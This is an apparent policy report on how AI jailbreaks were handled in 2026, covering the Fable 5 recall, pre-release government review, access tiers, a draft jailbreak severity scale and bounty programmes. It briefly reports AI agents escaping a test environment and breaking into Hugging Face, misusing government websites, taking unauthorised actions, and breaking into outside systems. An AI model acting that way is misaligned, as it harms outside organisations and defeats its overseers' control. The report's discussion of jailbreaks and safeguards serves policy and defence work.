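Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, found its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. Agency heads then approved them one by one.

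On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regain access to Mythos 5, the restricted version, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including the foreign ones. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, had already said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight", and the British MP Al Carns had complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. The ease of withdrawing a hosted model is a safety advantage for its developer, but it also gives other countries a reason to distrust the model.

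Anthropic trained a new safety classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it said, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only the technique Amazon reported and does not measure how well the classifier handles other ways of disguising a request.

The new classifier probably did little to hinder attackers. Fable still passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration, according to Anthropic's own tests. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, blocking it did little for security. The classifier mainly satisfied the government that Fable's safeguards worked as the company had promised.

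According to Anthropic's summary, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had sent Anthropic back to make further changes only days or weeks earlier, so it may have thought the safeguards strong overall while still wanting this gap closed. If it did think that highly of the original safeguards, the case for recalling the model looks weaker.

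The fix also made routine coding and debugging harder, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* objected that defenders do such work all day, and that most organisations needing help would never qualify for Mythos. Moussouris also thought that every American AI developer would now feel pressure to make its safeguards oversensitive to avoid being similarly singled out. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 with adjusted safeguards and new privacy protections for businesses, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), while keeping Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners.

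Anthropic also made commitments to the government. Before releasing models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials access to the models and their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the appropriate officials and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also show the government its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. For outside researchers, it opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne and announced a team to watch the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

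These promises go beyond California's reporting law, which does not require developers to report a jailbreak that has caused no harm. But they are voluntary, and Anthropic did not set a deadline in hours or days or define "significant". Anthropic had called Amazon's finding minor from the start, so under its own promise it might not have reported the jailbreak that led to the recall.

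## June to December 2026: government review before release and lasting tiers of access

Ten days before the US government ordered the export controls on Fable 5, President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to voluntarily let officials test their most capable models before release. The review process did not yet exist when OpenAI finished its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so on 26 June the company released it to about 20 customers that the administration had approved.

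### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The final version allows a review of up to 30 days, which PBS described as shorter than some in the industry had expected.

Under the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), three departments had 60 days to set up the review. They were the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The process has four steps:

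1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models reach it and so count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

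The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though many news reports described them as coming before the public release. The public could wait much longer, because the order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have a model first. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

The tests cover only hacking, so a model could be very good at biology and still fall outside the review. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has a minor role under the order, although it already had agreements with the main developers. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, and MeriTalk reported that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital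 Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

Under the order, officials cannot use its section on model review as authority for a mandatory licensing system. Nobody can rely on the order to sue the government, so a developer or customer who feels unfairly treated has little legal basis for a court challenge.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

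The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. It would stop groups from duplicating each other's searches, confirm the flaws they find, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had shown the need for this, because maintainers were receiving reports faster than they could handle them.

The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It can coordinate repairs but not order them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The missing detail on data protection is worrying because a central list of unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker. Experts interviewed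 in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the review framework. The administration did not publish it, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes it based on people familiar with the discussions and other news reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will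 run the review.

During the review, the developer reportedly has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access and limit its employees' use. This could be one of the framework's more valuable provisions, because companies often use new models internally for weeks before release. OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Their developers might benefit from fewer hurdles, but some fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. The omission also means that the review would not cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret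 on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Until it is published, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike.

The people in charge may also be changing. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. CISA, which had a leading role under the June order, was not included (Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The task force had begun work by 16 October with a 120-day deadline (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which would fall around mid-February 2027.

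### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's customer list

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but released it as a limited preview instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" on social media and said the government had requested it. The preview covered all three versions of the model: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) put the number of customers at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI named.

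Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. But Altman told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), which cited The Information. The Next Web (2026) also reported individual approvals, and called this the first time an American company had launched a leading model under a government-managed access list.

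OpenAI's own rules did not require the restriction. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore judged it below the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text.

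OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards. In higher-risk cases, if a classifier detects a possible violation, the system can pause the answer while a larger model checks the whole conversation to determine whether the answer should be withheld. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It acknowledged that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. But Altman had planned to launch openly, so the government's request is a more convincing explanation.

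OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from customers, defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the restriction as the fastest route to a wide release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, complained that officials were deciding who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

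The public rollout began on 9 July after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). The preview had lasted 13 days, so in this case the public lost little by waiting. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just watched the government force a competitor's models offline. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every developer. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

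### Approval by a company or by a government

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members largely by itself, while the government made the final decision on Sol's first customers.

| | Company approval | Government approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | The company sets them and may publish them | The hacking threshold is classified and the framework is secret |
| After a refusal | The applicant can try another developer | The same officials may control access to rival models |
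| Accountability | To customers, investors and, in some states, regulators | To Congress, the courts and voters, if they can find out what happened |
| Foreign users | Glasswing expanded to more than 15 countries | US organisations regained Mythos 5 before foreign ones |

A government may know things about an applicant that a company does not. Anthropic would have struggled to investigate on its own whether its South Korean telecommunications customer had links to China. But the administration published no evidence, and the customer had no obvious way to contest the suspicion.

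Companies have a commercial interest in admitting customers who pay well, and governments have political interests. In his Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access before an election and refuses the other party's. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants such restrictions to be temporary, public and open to challenge in court.

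*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* compares three ways to decide who gets which models. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody independent checks their decisions. Thresholds that regulators set in law have more authority, but they are crude and slow to change. The paper favours the third option, an independent body that certifies models against published criteria. The August framework has a regulator's power but lacks the main advantage of legal thresholds, that everyone can read them.

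### The tiers in late 2026

Since February 2026, OpenAI has given vetted security specialists wider access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. At the end of April, Altman announced GPT-5.5-Cyber for a select group of approved users, which Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) described as a response to Mythos Preview. In June, OpenAI offered versions of GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards to government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

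Anthropic still sells one underlying model in two versions, now called Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two routes to Mythos, the restricted version: a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the scan that cost $750 with Mythos Preview in April would now cost $240. Vetting is probably a bigger obstacle than price for many organisations.

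The verification programmes now cover more than the Mythos models because Anthropic's ordinary models have become as capable as earlier restricted ones. The table gives Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, a model below the Mythos class.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
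| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on all three. If Anthropic had kept its checks only on Mythos models, the model that was better at hacking would not have had them. Security teams can therefore apply for advanced hacking abilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well, while other users get those models with the protections on.

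Google has agreed to CAISI's tests and to the August framework. Under the June order, its most capable models could therefore also go first to trusted partners chosen with the government.

### One applicant's path

Suppose a small penetration-testing company in Lyon applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic has to establish that the company exists, does security work and can protect its accounts. These criteria resemble the ones Anthropic used in 2025 to exempt biologists from certain classifiers. Account security is the hardest to judge from outside, because it depends on every employee and supplier. The Discord group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through someone who worked for a contractor.

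Anthropic approves the company on 20 March. Its staff can now ask Mythos 5.2 to write an exploit that proves a client's system is vulnerable. They would need separate approval for advanced biology. If Anthropic applies the categories it used for Glasswing, building a computer worm remains forbidden.

On 30 April Anthropic's monitoring flags a request from the company to attack a bank that is not one of its clients. Anthropic keeps records for only 30 days by default, so investigators can read the company's requests back to 31 March, but those from its first eleven days are gone. If the company had already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of its data, it might have been allowed to keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2, and investigators would have no history to search. Anthropic plans to close this gap by running automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

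Anthropic can cut the company off immediately, but somebody also needs to warn the bank, because the company will still have any exploits it has already obtained. As a foreign customer, the company could also lose access without doing anything wrong, as Anthropic's users abroad did in June.

### OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra

Checking customers does not prevent harm that comes from the model's own behaviour. On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Ortutay reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, for the Associated Press, that the model was much better at completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Two days earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models after the discovery that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected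 ways.

Limiting access to approved customers does not protect even an honest, well-vetted customer if the model takes actions that nobody asked for. The federal tests might not help either, because under the June order they measure how well a model can hack, not whether it stays within its instructions. In this case the safeguard was that OpenAI's staff spoke up and the company listened. Anthropic's November comparisons for its own new models used the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that GPT-6.1 had not reached the public by then.

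### What outside testers can see

Before release, developers often let outside specialists test a model for dangerous abilities. These testers can easily miss some if they have too little access or time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it in practical terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access.

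| Level | What testers can do with the model | What they learn about it | When it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
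| AL3, white-box | Examine all the internal workings and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, a black-box tester who has only the public version cannot easily tell whether the model has the knowledge. Developers can help by giving black-box testers a version trained without refusals. A tester with white-box access could retrain the model to see whether the ability emerges, as someone who stole the weights might.

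A tester with deeper access could leak trade secrets or misuse an unprotected model, and the developer's staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything a tester does, and tools that let testers take some internal measurements without receiving the weights.

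The time testers have with a model matters as much as the access they get. Charnock and colleagues note that the British AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Their longest category of testing time is more than 20 working days, and a full 30-day federal review would contain about 21. The case of Fable 5 supports the longer period, because more time before the launch might have shown whether the British institute could complete its universal jailbreak.

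### How much time restriction buys

The British institute and Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Defenders therefore have about that long to find flaws, patch them and get the patches installed.

For example, the lag in patching an open-source flaw that Anthropic reported on 22 May 2026 can be counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. One maintainer might write a patch in two weeks, the average Anthropic gave for serious flaws, while another might take 90 days, the usual limit before publication.

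| | Patch after 14 days | Patch after 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch released | 5 June | 20 August |
| Time to install it, if open models lag by six months (7 October) | 124 days | 48 days |
| Time to install it, if they lag by four months (7 August) | 63 days | None; the patch is 13 days late |

With the faster maintainer, most users have enough time even on the shorter estimate. With the slower one, a hospital that installs updates every three months is exposed on either estimate. Many maintainers were slower still. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May had no known patch on 2 November, when even the longest of these lags had nearly ended.

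The lag estimates are averages over many tests, so an open model may match Mythos Preview at finding flaws well before it can turn them into reliable attacks. But attackers may not have to wait for an open model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI considered competitive with Mythos Preview at writing exploits, reached the public after 93 days. From then on, its safeguards were the main obstacle to misuse, and a good enough jailbreak would have ended the head start about a month before the four-month estimate.

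Safeguards on an open-weight model add very little to the head start. *MAIAM* cites researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 in computing costs. A government that wanted to lengthen the head start would therefore have to review open-weight models before their release, which the August framework apparently does not do.

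## July to November 2026: how jailbreaks are graded and reported

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), the scale it had begun writing with Amazon and other partners after the recall of Fable 5. It asked for criticism of the draft.

A scale helps companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first, since they cannot prevent all of them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Stronger safeguards are still worth building, because the proof does not rule out making the remaining jailbreaks harder to find.

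### What Fable's classifiers should block

How much a jailbreak matters depends partly on what the safeguards were supposed to stop. Along with the draft scale, Anthropic published a list of the kinds of hacking its safeguards are meant to stop.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
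| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to users it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; investigating break-ins | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

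Searching for flaws can count as either high-risk or low-risk dual use, depending on what other companies' models can do. As those models improve, a request can move from high-risk to low-risk even if Fable doesn't change. The severity scale also relies on this comparison with other companies' models.

### The four measures

The scale runs from CJS-0, which Anthropic calls informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers consider four things:

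- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work, or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if an expert has to sort the useful answers from the useless ones.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack the jailbreak works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
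- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The scoring then goes as follows:

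1. Reviewers score the capability gain. If it is zero, they stop, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
2. Otherwise they score the other three measures and add up all four.
3. The total gives a provisional level.
4. Reviewers can raise that level if they think it understates the real danger, but they cannot lower it.

A zero for breadth, ease or discoverability only reduces the total, so a widely known jailbreak of little use can outscore a secret one that is very dangerous. The table compares two invented jailbreaks, assuming that every measure runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

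| | Public trick that helps beginners a little | Confidential route to one severe flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 4 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 4 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 5 |

Anthropic allows for this problem by letting reviewers raise a jailbreak's level if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. Reviewers can also raise the level if the company has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if it becomes much worse when combined with other jailbreaks that are still open.

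Disclosure also affects the grade. If the finder of the confidential jailbreak posted it online, its discoverability score would rise from 0 to 4 and its total from 5 to 9. A company therefore has a legitimate safety reason, as well as a reputational one, to ask finders to stay silent.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic explains capability gain with the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. In its three hypothetical cases, somebody jailbreaks a model to find the flaw, and the model does essentially the same thing each time. Two of the cases take place in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then, so the jailbreak gives the attacker something new and rates as more severe. The third case involves a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability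 gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

The rule against lowering a level applies only within one assessment, so it does not prevent this drop. A later assessment starts again from the tools available on that date.

This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, since blocking a jailbreak that adds nothing would not stop any attacker. But the capability gain falls whenever the baseline rises, whether people end up safer or in more danger. With Log4Shell, the baseline rose because the flaw became public, and people were safer because defenders got patches and scanners for it. The baseline can also rise because a rival releases a model that finds unknown flaws. That puts people in more danger, because attackers have a new tool while the flaws are still there.

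Danger can therefore grow without the grades reflecting it. Suppose companies release a new model every three months, each slightly better at hacking than the last, and somebody jailbreaks every one. Each jailbreak gives attackers only a little more than they already had from the previous model, so it rates low. After a year, attackers can do much more, but no jailbreak has rated above low.

The problem is worse if some companies protect their models badly. FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), less than $300 was enough to defeat the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. If reviewers count the help available from a $300 jailbreak as an existing tool,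 the least protected model sets the baseline for all models, and a jailbreak of a well-protected model looks less serious.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. Five days after FAR.AI published its comparison, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of a single attempt breaking a model's protections against chemical-weapons requests at 5.7% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt were independent and had the same chance, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 69% for Neon and 25% for Astra. These figures are not comparable with FAR.AI's, which measure cost.

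Choosing a baseline was a known difficulty before Anthropic wrote its scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists it as an open question and suggests that companies could make progress by harmonising their practices. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Forum says every member has a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The thresholds in those frameworks may not provide a fixed reference, because thresholds can depend on a baseline too. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of biological weapons planning, the measured risk was the ratio between the results of people who had Claude and those of people who had only the internet, so it would shrink as free tools improved.

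One remedy would be to publish with each grade a list of which tasks, from a fixed set, the jailbroken model completed. Officials could then see that attackers can do things they could not do a year earlier, even when the jailbreak is graded CJS-0.

### Companies as their own graders

The draft scale builds in Anthropic's argument from the June dispute, because scoring now starts with the comparison with weaker models. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would be rated CJS-0. Officials had been worried about how powerful the model behind the safeguards was, and none of the four measures captures that directly. An official who rejected Anthropic's reasoning in June would have no obvious reason to accept it as the basis for a score.

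The rule against lowering a level does little to prevent self-serving grades. A company cannot calculate a high rating and then announce a medium one, but it can decide that the capability gain was zero and skip the rest of the scoring. To decide that, the company must judge its own product against what "comparable" tools can do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies tend to grade jailbreaks too low, because companies like to advertise how well their models resist outside testers. They also find the grades inconsistent, so a jailbreak that one company rates as most severe may barely interest another. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and has personal contacts at others, but the companies still dispute its severity ratings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

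Companies can reproduce a jailbreak quickly and search their own records to see whether anybody else has used it. This justifies having them do the first assessment, but not giving them the final say. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each company to publish a rubric that an outside expert could apply, and to let finders appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled that expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics, so that regular undergrading would be visible.

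Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, likewise doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies it grades, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards, own it. OWASP already has a draft scale, AIVSS, which covers poisoned training data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The newsletter's author has a stake in this recommendation as a founding member of the AIVSS project, but the project's other founders include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA.

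Any such scale can also be misused. CISA has stopped basing its patching rules for federal agencies on CVSS, whose scores leave out how exposed a system is and whether attackers are using the flaw. Resilient Cyber expects the same problem with jailbreak scores. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot, and Anthropic's four measures don't directly account for this.

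Organisations beyond Anthropic have since begun to shape how jailbreaks are graded. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system in November. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's measures. A scale shared by several rivals is harder for one company to skew in its own favour. But the Forum's members are still the companies whose failures it would grade, and they all benefit if jailbreaks in general look minor.

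Anthropic's scale covers only hacking. For jailbreaks that reveal how to make biological weapons, the company pays finders according to an internal rubric and at its "sole criteria and discretion" (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*).

### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

A grade is useful only if the company hears about the jailbreak. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared AI companies' routes for outsiders to report jailbreaks and judged that only Anthropic and OpenAI had concrete ones.

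| Company | Route | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, for hacking | A programme for Fable 5, open to anyone | No payment and no non-disclosure agreement; finders may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have coordinated the timing |
| Anthropic, for biology | A bounty for approved applicants | Up to $35,000 and a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | A bounty for approved applicants | A non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
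| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Outside the company's bounty programme |
| Meta | No concrete route | Its security programme excludes jailbreaks |

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do accept reports of ordinary security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. Google regards fixing jailbreaks as long-term work and prefers people to report them inside its products. If fixes are slow, that is a good reason for a longer embargo, but not for refusing detailed reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools and found that they could complain about a single answer but could not describe the method behind a jailbreak. Google did not acknowledge their feedback.

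Barton-Cooper had a worse experience with xAI. In October 2025 he emailed the company about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that its model had given clear instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Companies could ignore such reports for several reasons, including small safety teams and large numbers of trivial complaints. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest fear of lawsuits as another. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company might avoid keeping records of its models' dangers because victims could later use the records to prove negligence. Liability matters to the industry. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. A legal duty to acknowledge reports might therefore work better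 than an appeal to good practice, though none of this shows why xAI did not reply to one email.

Anthropic's two programmes both deal with abilities it considers dangerous, but only the hacking programme is open to everyone. Anthropic launched it after the government had forced Fable offline over a hacking jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference better than the level of danger does. There is also a safety argument for treating biology more strictly, because published instructions for making a pathogen cannot be withdrawn, whereas a software flaw can be patched after it becomes public.

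### What the non-disclosure agreements cover

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty get free access to a copy of its latest model with the current classifiers, and a set of harmful questions that a successful jailbreak must get the model to answer. They can say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They cannot reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic can indefinitely use and publish everything they submit.

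Keeping the questions and answers secret makes sense because they could help someone build a weapon. Secrecy about a repaired jailbreak is harder to justify, since a finder could withhold the prompt and still report that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the repair took.

The agreement also conflicts with what Anthropic asks of other researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers its websites and other internet-facing systems, tells anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each one. A participant in the biology bounty who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models would apparently need Anthropic's consent to tell the other companies.

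Even terms that are friendlier to researchers leave the company some control. On HackerOne, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish ordinary security flaws but asks them to tell nobody until it has confirmed in writing. Unless there is a deadline for that confirmation, researchers could wait indefinitely, which CERT/CC's 45-day rule was meant to prevent.

Strict terms can put off the people a company most needs. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, Hacker News users objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their findings. One wrote that the work was well within their interests but that the agreement was "a lot to ask". Forum comments cannot show how many skilled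 testers stay away. Those who do must keep any jailbreak they find to themselves or publish it, and many publish on the social network X. Anthropic has warned that a finder with no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it to criminals.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually replace this patchwork with an independent clearinghouse. In their plan, a finder submits a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse takes it from there:

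1. It checks the finder's identity and has them agree to limited confidentiality terms.
2. It grades the jailbreak against a shared rubric, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers are really dangerous.
3. It notifies every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a repair.
4. When the embargo ends, it helps the finder publish, pays a bounty from a fund that the companies provide, and adds the case to public statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each company takes to fix them.

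Under this arrangement, finders would no longer have to guess which company to contact, no single developer could suppress a report, and someone other than the developer would grade the jailbreak. The statistics would also show whether the same company's models kept failing, which individual reports cannot.

The plan also has weaknesses. The clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models in one place, making it as attractive to attackers as Gold Eagle's planned list of unpatched software flaws. It would be funded by the companies it monitors. It would also tell governments about jailbreaks at the same time as developers, which would repeat part of what went wrong in June, when officials acted about a day after hearing of Amazon's finding. Even under an embargo, a government could act on a jailbreak before the public learned of it. An independent grade attached to the report might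 persuade officials to wait, if they trusted the clearinghouse more than they trusted Anthropic.

FLARE-AI, the university researchers' tool for sending reports to CERT/CC, provides part of the infrastructure needed for reporting. It is open-source, so other organisations could build on it.

The companies can also share information about jailbreaks with each other privately. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and dangerous new abilities (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*). By February 2026 the Forum had put rules for this into practice, and its examples of what members may share include both jailbreaks and descriptions of them (Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*).

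This partly makes up for the non-disclosure agreements, because a member company can warn its rivals about a jailbreak even if the finder is not allowed to. But the finder cannot check whether the company has done so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel, which would at least show whether warnings are getting through.

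## July to September 2026: companies disclose that their models broke into outside systems

Between 16 July and 25 September 2026, the public learned of a series of cases in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had entered or attacked other organisations' systems without permission. Most of the models were being tested for hacking ability at the time, with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI disclosed one break-in a day after discovering it. Google waited about seven weeks and confirmed its case only after a newspaper asked.

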